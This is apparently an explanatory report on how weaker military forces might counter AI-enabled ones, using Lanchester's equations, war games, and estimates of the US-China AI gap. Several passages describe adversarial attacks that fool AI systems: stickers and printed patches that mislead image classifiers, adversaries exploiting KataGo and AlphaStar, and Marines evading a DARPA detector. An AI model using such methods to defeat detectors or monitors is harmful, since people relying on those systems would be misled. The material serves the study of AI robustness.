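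Image recognition has had a problem like KataGo's for more than a decade. A classifier is a program that labels pictures. An attacker who can measure how its output shifts as the pixels change can combine many tiny changes to produce a wrong label. The altered picture may look the same to a person. In 2018 American researchers got a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting a few black and white stickers on the sign. The next year a Belgian group printed a colourful square that hid a person from a common detection program when held in front of the body.

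Training image classifiers on altered images helps them resist such alterations, but it takes a lot of computing power. By 2024, on a standard set of small photographs, the best classifiers trained this way correctly labelled about 94 percent of ordinary pictures but only about 74 percent of pictures that an attacker had subtly altered. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still describes the weakness as an established fact about such networks. It also presents a faster way to find situations in which a game-playing program blunders, without training an adversary. This helps attackers, but developers can run the same search before releasing a program.

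Training methods are also improving. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) addresses cooperative games, where an attacker can ruin the score just by refusing to play properly, which reveals little about its partner's weaknesses. The paper's method restricts the attacker to moves that would make sense with some partner. Programs trained against such attackers scored well against the attacks in the paper's tests, but KataGo's history shows that attacks devised later are harder to withstand.

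### When the target changes

The attackers in all these experiments could study a target that stayed the same while they worked. The match with Shin was different, but KataGo did not learn between games there either. An enemy in war changes, and a more capable AI system might revise its methods within hours.

The Go results suggest that a recipe for beating such a target would not work for long. KataGo learned to stop each known attack with little computation, and Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against one early version did poorly against later ones. An attacker would have to keep finding new flaws. Retraining the adversary after KataGo's first repair took about 1,155 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or a little over one day on a thousand of them. On a laptop it would take years. If the target retrained itself after every loss, the contest would depend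 on which side adapted faster, and the side with more computing power would have a large advantage.

But each repair left related flaws open, so a target that learns could keep losing for some time. Software security offers some evidence of this. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents took turns attacking and defending programs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one of them, the defender's change stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the change and found a way around it. In 92 of 524 checks made after the defender had stopped the original attack, at least one other known attack still worked.

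Those 117 rounds came from continuing contests, so they are not independent trials. The attacker was no weaker than the defender, could see every repair, and needed only one way in. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to repair software completely than about low-tech opponents. It does show that a target can change repeatedly and still be beaten.

Tseng and colleagues propose testing defences that update while an adversary is still looking for a flaw, but they did not build such a defence. A system that learns during a contest would have a new weakness, because an opponent could teach it something false, much as the North Vietnamese fed false sounds to American sensors.

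### The Marines and the cardboard box

The most popular story of people outwitting a military AI system comes from Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people as part of Squad X, a programme to give infantry squads AI and robots. According to Business Insider, the engineers spent six days improving the system with a team of Marines. The Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to reach and touch it undetected.

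All eight Marines who tried to approach a DARPA robot undetected succeeded, according to the passage quoted in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The system probably missed them because its engineers had trained it on people walking, not on people somersaulting or hiding under a box.

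The story of Marines hiding from an AI camera in a cardboard box is a good illustration but very weak evidence. The book relies on the recollection of one man, quoted as "Phil", who was probably Phil Root, the officer who managed Squad X. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* and the other press accounts repeat the same passage, so they don't independently confirm it. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes a field test of two Squad X systems with Marines in California, which may or may not have been the same occasion.

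The story doesn't give a date, the number of attempts, or how often the system detected people who approached normally. The Marines had spent almost a week with the system and knew what it had learned to look for, much as the Go adversary had trained against KataGo. Enemy soldiers would seldom know so much, and the engineers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data by the following week. The Marines found a blind spot in an experimental detector, but that doesn't give them a reliable way past the next one.

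### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a three-week war game that combined live and simulated forces. It involved about 13,500 people and cost about $250 million. The American side, Blue, fought Red, a fictional Persian Gulf state whose forces were led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper. Blue had much better sensors and weapons. Its planning system represented Red's armed forces, economy and politics as a network so that planners could choose which parts to hit.

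Blue sent a fleet into the Gulf and issued an ultimatum. It had knocked out Red's communication lines, expecting Red to switch to satellite and mobile phones that Blue could intercept. Red's commander, Van Riper, instead sent orders by motorcycle courier and in coded phrases in the call to prayer, and launched aircraft with signal lights instead of radio. He then struck first, and a salvo of cruise missiles, followed by small boats, some on suicide missions, overwhelmed the fleet's defences within minutes. Blue lost 16 ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. In a real war, about 20,000 people might have died.

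The organisers refloated the fleet and continued. Van Riper said they then ordered Red to turn on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them and forbade Red to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He stepped down as Red's commander partway through and complained that the organisers had scripted the outcome.

The command denied rigging the game. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked whether it would have been better for troops killed in the game on the first day to sit idle for the next 13. Restarting the game let thousands of real soldiers carry out their scheduled drills. Defenders of the exercise have also argued that the simulation placed the ships closer to shore than a real commander would and represented their defences badly.

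Pace had a fair point about the restart, but it does not address Van Riper's complaint about the rules that followed. The command's own final report acknowledged that the organisers eventually constrained Red so much that the end was scripted. Blue's final victory is therefore not evidence that its methods worked. The opening attack is better evidence because Van Riper was free to choose it, but it happened only once, in a simulation whose accuracy was disputed.

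Red exposed a fragile assumption in Blue's concept. Blue's planners had modelled how Red would respond to an American attack, but they gave little weight to the possibility that Red would attack first. Better software for the same analysis might not have helped. It is harder to say how a real fleet would have fared. The Iran war did not settle the question, because Iran's hold on the strait did not depend on sinking American warships.

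The game's fame is also misleading. People remember Millennium Challenge because the weaker side won and the organisers restarted it, while exercises that the stronger side wins as expected rarely make the news. Red's one win doesn't show whether it would have won most games under the same rules or lost 99 out of 100.

### A tabletop battle with robotic vehicles

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, ran a smaller experiment at RAND. They adapted a commercial tabletop game so that a company of American troops (perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers) fought a Russian one. They played a baseline game, then one in which some vehicles had AI. The rules covered remotely operated robotic combat vehicles, others that drove and fought by themselves, and vehicles whose AI helped the crew notice threats.

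The remotely operated vehicles were easier to exploit than the autonomous or crewed ones because they depended on a radio link, which the rules let an enemy jam. Players mostly sent the robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts, often explicitly as bait to make the enemy fire and reveal its position. The stronger side came up with this use of expensive technology, which the designers might not have planned.

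Two games cannot show that AI changes who wins, because dice, players and learning between the games all affect the result. The researchers also wrote the jamming rules themselves, so the game could show how players respond to effective jamming but not whether jamming works. The war in Ukraine has since supported the assumption that it does.

### AI planners against people

Video games provide better-controlled contests between people and AI systems that plan a battle. In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies and fight in real time. AlphaStar had beaten two professionals ten games to none, but it lost a further game to one of them, Grzegorz Komincz. He repeatedly flew a transport with a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned much of its army around to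 deal with them, and he withdrew. That gave him time to build the force that won the game.

Komincz found the weakness during the game, without the kind of access that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo. But DeepMind had only recently trained that version of AlphaStar, and had newly limited it to seeing part of the map at a time, as a human does. DeepMind then trained AlphaStar in a league that included programs trained to find its weaknesses. By autumn 2019 it ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. Tseng and colleagues consider training against a similarly varied population of opponents a promising way to make Go programs more robust.

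An open challenge in April 2019 came closer to measuring how often people can beat such a system. Over several days, OpenAI let the public play its program for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The program won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games. The few teams that beat it used ordinary equipment and had little time to study it. The result comes from one game with fixed rules, and the challengers would probably have won more often if they had had months to practise against a program that did not change.

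Military tests of AI planners have mostly compared plans without letting an enemy respond to them. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, software and human staff worked on the same problems. Major General Robert Claude said afterwards that the software produced options in about ten seconds and the people took about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans were workable. Such a test can measure speed and catch obvious errors. Without an opposing commander like Van Riper, it cannot show how a plan would fare against someone who had studied the software and was trying to make it fail.

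## Mathematical models of numbers, hiding and adaptation speed

Tests can use only machines that already exist, but an analyst can use an equation to calculate how many cheap weapons or decoys would offset one side's lead, whatever its size. Even when the arithmetic is correct, changing a single assumption can reverse the answer.

### Lanchester's square law

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester used the best-known equations of this kind to explain why a commander should concentrate forces. M. Osipov had published similar equations in Russia a year earlier. The Spectator (1916), reviewing Lanchester's book, remarked that commanders had followed this principle since at least the time of Philip of Macedon.

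Suppose that Red has A aircraft and Blue has B. Each Red aircraft destroys α Blue ones an hour, and each Blue aircraft destroys β Red ones. The two numbers then fall at these rates:

- dA/dt = −βB
- dB/dt = −αA

Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how effective each one is. Everyone is in plain view, so a survivor can always find a target.

To see who wins, take the quantities αA² and βB² and work out how fast each one changes:

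- d(αA²)/dt = 2αA × dA/dt = −2αβAB
- d(βB²)/dt = 2βB × dB/dt = −2αβAB

The quantities αA² and βB² fall at the same rate, so their difference stays constant throughout the battle. If αA² is larger at the start, Red will still have aircraft when Blue has none. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Doubling quality doubles strength, but doubling numbers quadruples it, because each extra aircraft adds fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over one more target.

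### Three hundred good aircraft against 950 cheap ones

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), applies the law to autonomous aircraft. In the example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, Red has 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as one of Blue's 950 simpler drones. Red's strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and Blue's is 950² = 902,500, so Blue wins. The difference of 92,500 stays constant throughout the battle, so Blue has √92,500, or about 304, drones left when Red's last fighter is gone.

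ScienceBlog describes Red's advantage as nine kills for every loss. Under the square law, that rate holds only when the two sides are equal in number. In this battle Blue loses 646 drones to destroy 300 fighters, or about 2.2 drones for each fighter. If Red's fighters destroyed nine drones for every loss regardless of the numbers, they would win easily.

The same ratio appears in the report's historical case. In 1945 Germany's jet fighter, the Me 262, was about nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven P-51, so by the square law three P-51s for each jet would have cancelled that edge. Burdette and colleagues suggest that nine to one is probably close to the most that any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. The 1991 war against Iraq shows that battles can be much more lopsided when the opponent is less capable. The equations also leave out how American pilots countered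 the Me 262, which was by waiting near its airfields and attacking as it took off or landed.

Whether a larger force of weaker aircraft is worth buying depends on price. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, Blue could buy 1,410 drones for the cost of Red's 300 fighters. The price gap might be smaller if the better aircraft were also uncrewed.

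The table shows how both versions of the battle end under different assumptions. Under the linear law, strength is quality multiplied by numbers, without squaring the numbers. Some analysts raise numbers to the power of 1.5 as a compromise between the linear and square laws.

| Assumption | 300 fighters against 950 drones | 300 fighters against 1,410 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, all at once | Drones win, 304 left | Drones win, 1,085 left |
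| Square law, drones arrive in two equal groups | Fighters win, 200 left | Drones win, 429 left |
| Exponent of 1.5 | Fighters win, 156 left | Drones win, 337 left |
| Linear law | Fighters win, 194 left | Fighters win, 143 left |

The 950 drones win only in the first row, and Red could reverse that result with 17 more fighters. At equal spending, the drones win in every row but the last. The case for large numbers of cheap drones therefore depends more on the price gap than on the example ScienceBlog reported.

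In the second row, Red's fighters meet half the enemy at a time and win both battles, which is why Lanchester wrote about concentration. A side with faster aircraft and better information could try to arrange such battles, and AI that coordinated hundreds of aircraft might make this easier.

### When the square law fails

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) lists the conditions for the square law: the two forces are fully exposed to each other, every unit can aim at the enemy, and neither side gets reinforcements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) gives two linear laws for other kinds of fighting. One covers ancient combat with hand weapons, in which soldiers fight one on one while the rest wait behind them. The other covers indirect fire, such as artillery aimed at an area, where the larger force fires more shells but also offers more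 targets, and the two effects cancel out.

Range also matters, because a drone that cannot get close enough to shoot adds no firepower. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one swarm attacking another. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical value, the attackers fought as though they were 10 to 100 times as numerous. Under the square law, a tenfold gain in numbers is worth a hundredfold gain in quality, so this effect is far larger than the Me 262's edge. The result comes from one scenario, but it suggests that a large enough lead could make the other side's weapon useless in any quantity it could afford.

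Other results depend on details that seem minor. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), a swarm defends a valuable target from 50 attackers with longer-range weapons. One version of the model required about 52 defenders, and another about 65. A third suggested that far fewer than 50 would be enough, but only because destroyed defenders kept driving attackers away. When the defenders had the stronger weapons, the first version required 37 and the second 30, making the first the more cautious of the two.

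Missiles need a different model because they arrive in bursts and the target can shoot them down. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published one in 1995. Suppose that five ships can each intercept six missiles in a salvo, and that two hits sink a ship. The ships can stop a salvo of 30 missiles, but ten missiles from a salvo of 40 would get through, enough to sink all five ships. A small increase in the number of cheap weapons can therefore have a sudden effect, as it did when Van Riper's missiles overwhelmed the fleet's defences in Millennium Challenge. Adding a few interceptors can help the defender just as suddenly.

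Real battles have not clearly confirmed any of these laws. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted Lanchester's equations to losses in the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes and found that none of the basic versions fitted particularly well. The equations are useful for identifying the assumptions an argument needs, but they are poor at predicting who will win.

### RAND's four contests

In their RAND report, Burdette and colleagues divide war into four contests and consider how AI might change each. The first is between quantity and quality. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more overall to overcome its opponent's better equipment. Autonomous aircraft need no cockpit, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store them for years, like missiles. Burdette and colleagues therefore expect that the larger force could sometimes be cheaper. The political scientist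 Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for cheap drones with accuracy that once required expensive cruise missiles.

The second contest, between hiding and finding, matters most to a weaker side. According to the RAND report, AI will probably thicken the fog of war in some ways.

In the third contest, between central and local command, the report predicts less change than many people expect. It argues that "mission command", in which senior leaders set the aims and local units decide how to reach them, will last. AI able to direct a whole army might seem to favour central control, and swarms that make their own decisions might seem to favour local control. But however intelligent headquarters and the units at the front become, the report argues, each will know things the other does not. This argument assumes that communication is slow or unreliable. Over a link that no enemy could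 jam, headquarters could learn most of what the front knows, so a leader with better communications might gain more from central control than the report suggests.

The fourth contest is between cyber attack and cyber defence. Attackers now have the easier task, since they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code while defenders must protect everything. Burdette and colleagues think AI could reduce this advantage by producing code that has far fewer flaws when it is released. The experiment in which AI attackers kept beating repaired programs does not contradict them, because it did not involve writing better code from the start. If they are right, a poor opponent would lose one of its cheapest ways of harming a rich one. But the AI systems that guard a network would become targets, and an attacker who took one over could reach everything it protects.

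The report advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Weaker forces have traditionally used several of these, which suggests that a strong state could adopt them too.

### Why AI may help the hider

Even before the present generation of AI, RAND researchers doubted that better sensors and computers would let armies see the whole battlefield, as armies have long hoped. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued in *Military Deception* that "technologies of misdirection are winning". The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) sums up the uses of AI in war as "find and fool", because AI finds objects in a cluttered scene better and faster than people do, but opponents can fool it easily.

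The 2026 RAND report describes "fog of war machines", software that plans deception as other software plans air strikes. According to ScienceBlog, such a system would direct physical and electronic decoys, move troops while no satellite was overhead, send false radio traffic, and reveal some real units when that would add to the confusion. Past deceptions, such as the invented armies that hid the plans for D-Day, often depended on a few talented amateurs, while armies have worked systematically on finding the enemy for decades. There may therefore be more room to improve hiding than finding.

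Burdette and colleagues also give two reasons why more intelligence would not solve the finder's problem. First, combining reports from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly as the number of reports grows. This is the weaker reason because it concerns the hardest cases, and radar operators already track many aircraft at once with approximate methods that usually work. Second, even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it does not have. Maven had this problem with Iran's tunnels. But the leader can collect more information, for instance by putting sensors in new places, so this limit depends on how many sensors it can build and place.

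A small calculation shows how the contest develops. Suppose that a country has 100 missile launchers and 900 decoys.

- If the attacker cannot tell them apart, it needs 1,000 weapons to be sure of hitting every launcher.
- If its software labels 90 percent of each kind correctly, it will aim at 90 launchers and 90 decoys, and needs 180 weapons.
- If the software is right 99 percent of the time, it will aim at 99 launchers and 9 decoys, and needs 108 weapons.

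Better software has removed most of the decoys' value. Because the attacker's error rate has fallen tenfold, the defender would need ten times as many decoys, 9,000, to make the attacker waste 90 weapons again. Cheap decoys can therefore offset better software, but only if the defender can build them faster than the software improves. More convincing decoys would also work, if the defender knew which details the software used.

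Hiding affects the arithmetic of numbers too. In 1962 S. J. Deitchman adapted Lanchester's equations to guerrilla war, in a paper that *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) cites along with several later versions. Guerrillas in ambush can see the regular soldiers and aim at them. The soldiers cannot see the guerrillas, so they fire into the area, and their hits depend on how many guerrillas are there. With R soldiers and G guerrillas, the losses are:

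- dR/dt = −gG
- dG/dt = −rRG

Here g is the number of soldiers each guerrilla kills an hour, and r measures how effective the soldiers' blind fire is. The same method as before shows that rR²/2 − gG stays constant, so the soldiers win only if R is greater than √(2gG/r).

Suppose 100 guerrillas each kill one soldier every ten hours (g is 0.1). In the open, 101 equally good soldiers would beat them. If the guerrillas hide, each soldier's rate of killing drops to a tenth at first, and it falls further as fewer guerrillas remain (r is 0.0001). Winning then takes more than √200,000 soldiers, or about 447. If the guerrillas also spread out over ten times the area, it takes about 1,414.

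A sensor network that showed every soldier where the guerrillas were would put the battle back under the square law, and 101 soldiers would again be enough. Finding people therefore multiplies the value of every soldier the leader already has. The mechanised armies Lyall and Wilson studied had the firepower but not this ability to find people.

### Countermeasures against a stream of new weapons

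Decoys stop working once the finder learns to recognize them. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) lists faster adaptation among six trends changing how armies deceive each other. None of the models above includes adaptation, because each assumes that both sides keep the same methods for the whole battle.

In a simple model of adaptation, invented for illustration and not fitted to data, the leader fields a new weapon every L weeks and the weaker side takes C weeks to counter each one. The leader then has an uncountered weapon for a share C/L of the time. If C is larger than L, each new weapon arrives before the weaker side has countered the last one, so the leader always has an uncountered weapon.

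The table sets C at six weeks, the French armed forces staff's rough estimate for the war in Ukraine.

| Leader fields a new weapon | Share of time with an unanswered weapon, regular intervals | Same share, random intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Every 52 weeks | 12% | 11% |
| Every 12 weeks | 50% | 39% |
| Every 4 weeks | 100% | 78% |

The middle column assumes that new weapons arrive on a fixed schedule and that each one matters as much as the last. It also assumes that every weapon has a countermeasure that works completely and permanently, and that the weaker side can develop several countermeasures at once.

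In the last column, new weapons arrive at random rather than on a fixed schedule, with the same average interval. The share becomes 1 − e^(−C/L), the chance that at least one has appeared in the past C weeks. Random arrival helps the weaker side because some weapons arrive close together, which gives it longer gaps between others to catch up.

Dropping the assumption that the weaker side can work on several countermeasures at once harms it much more. Suppose it has one team of engineers, which must finish each countermeasure before starting the next. If the leader fields a new weapon every four weeks, it will have fielded 13 by the end of a year, and the team will have countered eight. That leaves a backlog of five, which keeps growing.

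The averages are also of little use for a short war. In the 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a countermeasure that took six weeks would have arrived with two days left, even if Azerbaijan had fielded no more new weapons.

### When the leader has numbers and speed

In these equations, the stronger side can also build in large numbers. If Red in the RAND example built 950 of its better fighters instead of 300, it would destroy Blue's 950 drones and lose about 54 fighters. Blue would then need more than 2,850 drones to win. Software that flies a cheap drone can also fly the leader's drones, and AI that cut the cost of design and manufacture would let the leader build more of everything. A weaker side can count on winning by numbers only if the leader cannot, or does not want to, mass-produce weapons.

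If military research ran ten times faster, as in OpenAI's scenario, and everything else sped up equally, a side that produced a new weapon every 52 weeks would produce one every 5.2 weeks. A weaker side that adapted as fast as the armies in Ukraine, with a countermeasure in six weeks, would then always be too late, because the next weapon would already have arrived.

Other steps might not speed up as much as research. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning an AI race guarantees no military benefit unless the winner knows how to turn better AI into victory. That includes fielding new weapons. Suppose research takes 26 of the 52 weeks, and building the weapon, delivering it and training its users takes the other 26. Making research ten times as fast would cut the interval to 28.6 weeks and raise the share of time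 with an unanswered weapon from 12 to 21 percent. To reach 100 percent, the leader would have to cut the whole interval to six weeks, which would also require much faster production, delivery and training.

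## What the evidence says about a leading AI developer or state

A leader that fielded each new weapon before its opponents could counter the last one would always have a weapon they could not stop. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo expect AI to make a country, or even a single project, that fast. Others think the leader might grow too rich for anyone to compete with. Rivals in past wars were mostly a few years apart, so these arguments depend on how AI would turn a short lead into a long one.

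### From months to decades

In the essay series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence would then give as large a military advantage as the coalition's 20 to 30 year technological lead over Iraq in 1991. If AI improved itself quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be enough, because AI could go from about human level to far beyond it in that time.

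A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed. At that rate, a three-year lead equals 30 years of normal progress, and a one-year lead equals ten. For a one-year lead to match the Gulf War gap, progress would have to be 20 to 30 times the normal speed.

The Gulf War also probably overstates the advantage of a technological lead. The computer reconstruction of 73 Easting suggested that Iraqi mistakes greatly reduced the victors' losses. A competent army 20 to 30 years behind might still have lost, but it would probably have inflicted more casualties. Aschenbrenner's second example has held up less well. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders intercepted "99%". In 2026 Iran damaged American bases and forced the United States to use up most of its Patriots. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robot factories would build interceptors by the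 million, which makes his case depend on production as much as on intelligence.

In an AI Impacts essay, Kokotajlo asks how one project could get far ahead while everyone else was also speeding up. In his model, each project can use every published invention plus those it has kept private. The project with the most private inventions is ahead, even if the rest of the world together invents much more. He expects research to run 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, but leaks and spying to continue at about today's pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. He puts the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

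A leader that keeps its inventions secret pulls ahead faster when everyone else publishes less. If the leader makes 12 inventions a month, its nearest rival makes 10, and both keep them secret, the leader has 144 after a year and the rival reaches that number 2.4 months later. If both can also use 60 published inventions a month, the leader has 864 after a year and the rival is only about ten days behind. Both gaps would be wider if having more inventions sped up research, but the argument that secrecy creates a lead is still much stronger when others publish little.

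AI companies have been only partly secretive. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability, but by June it was selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. A rival that can buy access to a model can train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. This kind of leak happens at computer speed, so the human pace Kokotajlo describes does not limit it.

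He also describes a lead that shrinks to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But at the speeds he assumes, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. The low end of that range is not far above the gaps of under three years that Biddle found between opponents in land wars.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought considers a leader that attacks nobody. Once AI and robots can do all work, an economy can spend its output on more of these workers, which produce more output, so growth speeds up. Davidson uses a simple equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts twice as large as another, the larger one's output approaches infinity by the time the smaller one's has doubled. No real economy could do that, but the equation shows how a modest head start could become overwhelming.

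Davidson adds that countries that trade grow as a bloc, so the leader needs more than half of world output, or the others could combine and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might temporarily cut output to a third. Davidson finds copying by other countries the most serious objection, partly because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI would earn the most by, for example, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany.

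Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, built a model to find out when an early lead grows and when it fades. It follows two blocs of countries and the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. When hardware is plentiful and the leader's head start has ended, the first two gaps change like this:

- dx/dt = −ax + bz
- dz/dt = cx − ez

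Here x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, on a logarithmic scale. The follower closes the quality gap at rate a and the gap in use at rate e. The parameter b measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, and c measures how much more AI gets used as it improves. The gaps grow without limit if bc is larger than ae. For example, if a is 0.15 and e is 0.2, ae is 0.03. The lead then fades if b and c are both 0.15, since bc is 0.0225, and grows if both are 0.2, since bc is 0.04.

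The lead can grow more directly if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outpace copying. In that case, *a* becomes negative and the quality gap becomes self-reinforcing. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also spend its extra income on more chips and data centres.

Nobody knows the values of b and c, so Sytsma drew them at random between 0 and 1, drew the other parameters from similarly wide ranges, and ran the model 4,000 times. In about half of the runs, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the gap closed. These shares depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities. With the range used for that parameter, research fed on itself in about five of every eight runs, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without self-feeding research, 82 reached a hundredfold gap,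 or about one in 18.

The top of that range depends on Sytsma's guess that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed would survive leaks, spying and imitation. Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and his critics is about how much of such a gain would survive. The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers, assumes that AI stays under control, and leaves out alliances.

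In the model, the follower can fight back, for instance by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supplies. The strongest version of this policy, started after the leader was already five times richer, prevented 93 percent of the hundredfold gaps that arose without self-feeding research, but only 12 percent of those that arose with it. Followers who want to resist would have to act early.

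Sytsma does not claim that a rich leader could compel others by force, and the Iran war suggests that wealth alone would not be enough. American output was more than 50 times Iran's by Feldstein's figures, yet Iran still kept most tanker crews afraid of the Strait of Hormuz. A hundredfold gap might come with better weapons, but the United States was already rich enough in 2026 to spend far more than it did, and chose not to.

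### How far ahead the leader was in 2026

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so a national lead is usually measured by the gap between US models and the best Chinese ones. Estimates of this gap vary widely. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, and the Artificial Analysis index is a commercial ranking of models.

| Source | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
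| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 on its capabilities index | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* | The same model | 3 to 6 months |
| Stanford's AI Index, reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) | Best models, April 2026 | 2.7% |
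| China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) | Best models, October 2026 | About 3% |
| 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* | Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | 65 points to 47 |

A 3 percent gap and an eight-month gap can both be right, because benchmark scores bunch together once most of the questions have become easy. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a popular ranking of text answers. By December, a later Kimi model ranked twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only American models. But the index had switched in late October to harder tasks, with more software engineering and science, and the same model ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 thinks the new tests reveal a gap that the old ones hid. That seems right for war, where the ability to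 carry out long technical work matters more than the ability to answer well.

The American lead over China may be growing. CFR suggests that American companies are pulling ahead by using AI to develop AI. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That gap would still be within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

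For a seven-month lead to equal 30 years of weapons development, military technology would have to advance about 51 times faster than normal. A four-month lead would require a speed-up of 90 times, and a 14-month lead about 26 times. At ten times the normal speed, seven months is worth less than six years. No published measurement shows weapons development speeding up by anywhere near this much, and a lead in language models is not the same as a lead in weapons. Without a large speed-up, the American lead in AI looks more like the gap of months between Russia and Ukraine than the gap between the coalition and Iraq.

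Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a very advanced AI system might defeat opponents who had only today's AI, but not opponents one step behind. Control over rivals might therefore depend on the size of the lead, although people often imagine a level of AI that gives its owner control over everyone below it. If levels were numbered upwards, the leader might need to be at 30 while its rivals were at 15. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly holds that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not be decisive.

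Rivals can also steal a leader's models and algorithms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies reach level two or three, while only level five would stop a determined, well-funded state. Aschenbrenner thinks American labs could build an advantage in algorithms worth as much as having a computer cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but will lose it all to spies unless they improve their security. A rival would still need chips to run a stolen model, so theft would not make it equal to the leader.

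### Putting AI into an army

A better AI model gives a military an advantage only once the military uses it. According to Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory", the speed of adoption depends on money and on how much an organisation must change to use the new technology. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, builds on this theory. He uses autonomous drones as a test case to sort the obstacles to adoption into eight kinds, and asks which would remain in a total war with an equal opponent.

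| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object detection is about 30% worse on drone-sized computers than in the lab | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | Helicopter units sidelined the drones they were meant to work with | Resistance fades once the danger is plain |
| Bureaucracy | A new army fitness test took 12 years | Speeds up |
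| Politics | Government shutdowns delay budgets | Among the first to fall |
| Industry | Batteries and rare earths come from China | Largely remains |
| Testing | The B-29 bomber, rushed into service, lost more aircraft to engine trouble than to the enemy | Speeds up, with a minimum standard |
| Integration | Ukraine waited 15 months for promised F-16s, then months more to use them well | Largely remains |
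| Oversight | People must approve the use of force | Remains for now |

The wars already described mostly support Steckler. The United States responded late to Shaheds, and armies kept buying armoured vehicles for use against insurgents. Militaries change software faster, but not always fast enough to preserve a short lead. The Iran war began 15 months after Palantir's 2024 announcement about Claude. At their average lag, Chinese developers would have matched the 2024 model well before the war began. The Pentagon could keep its lead only by replacing the model regularly.

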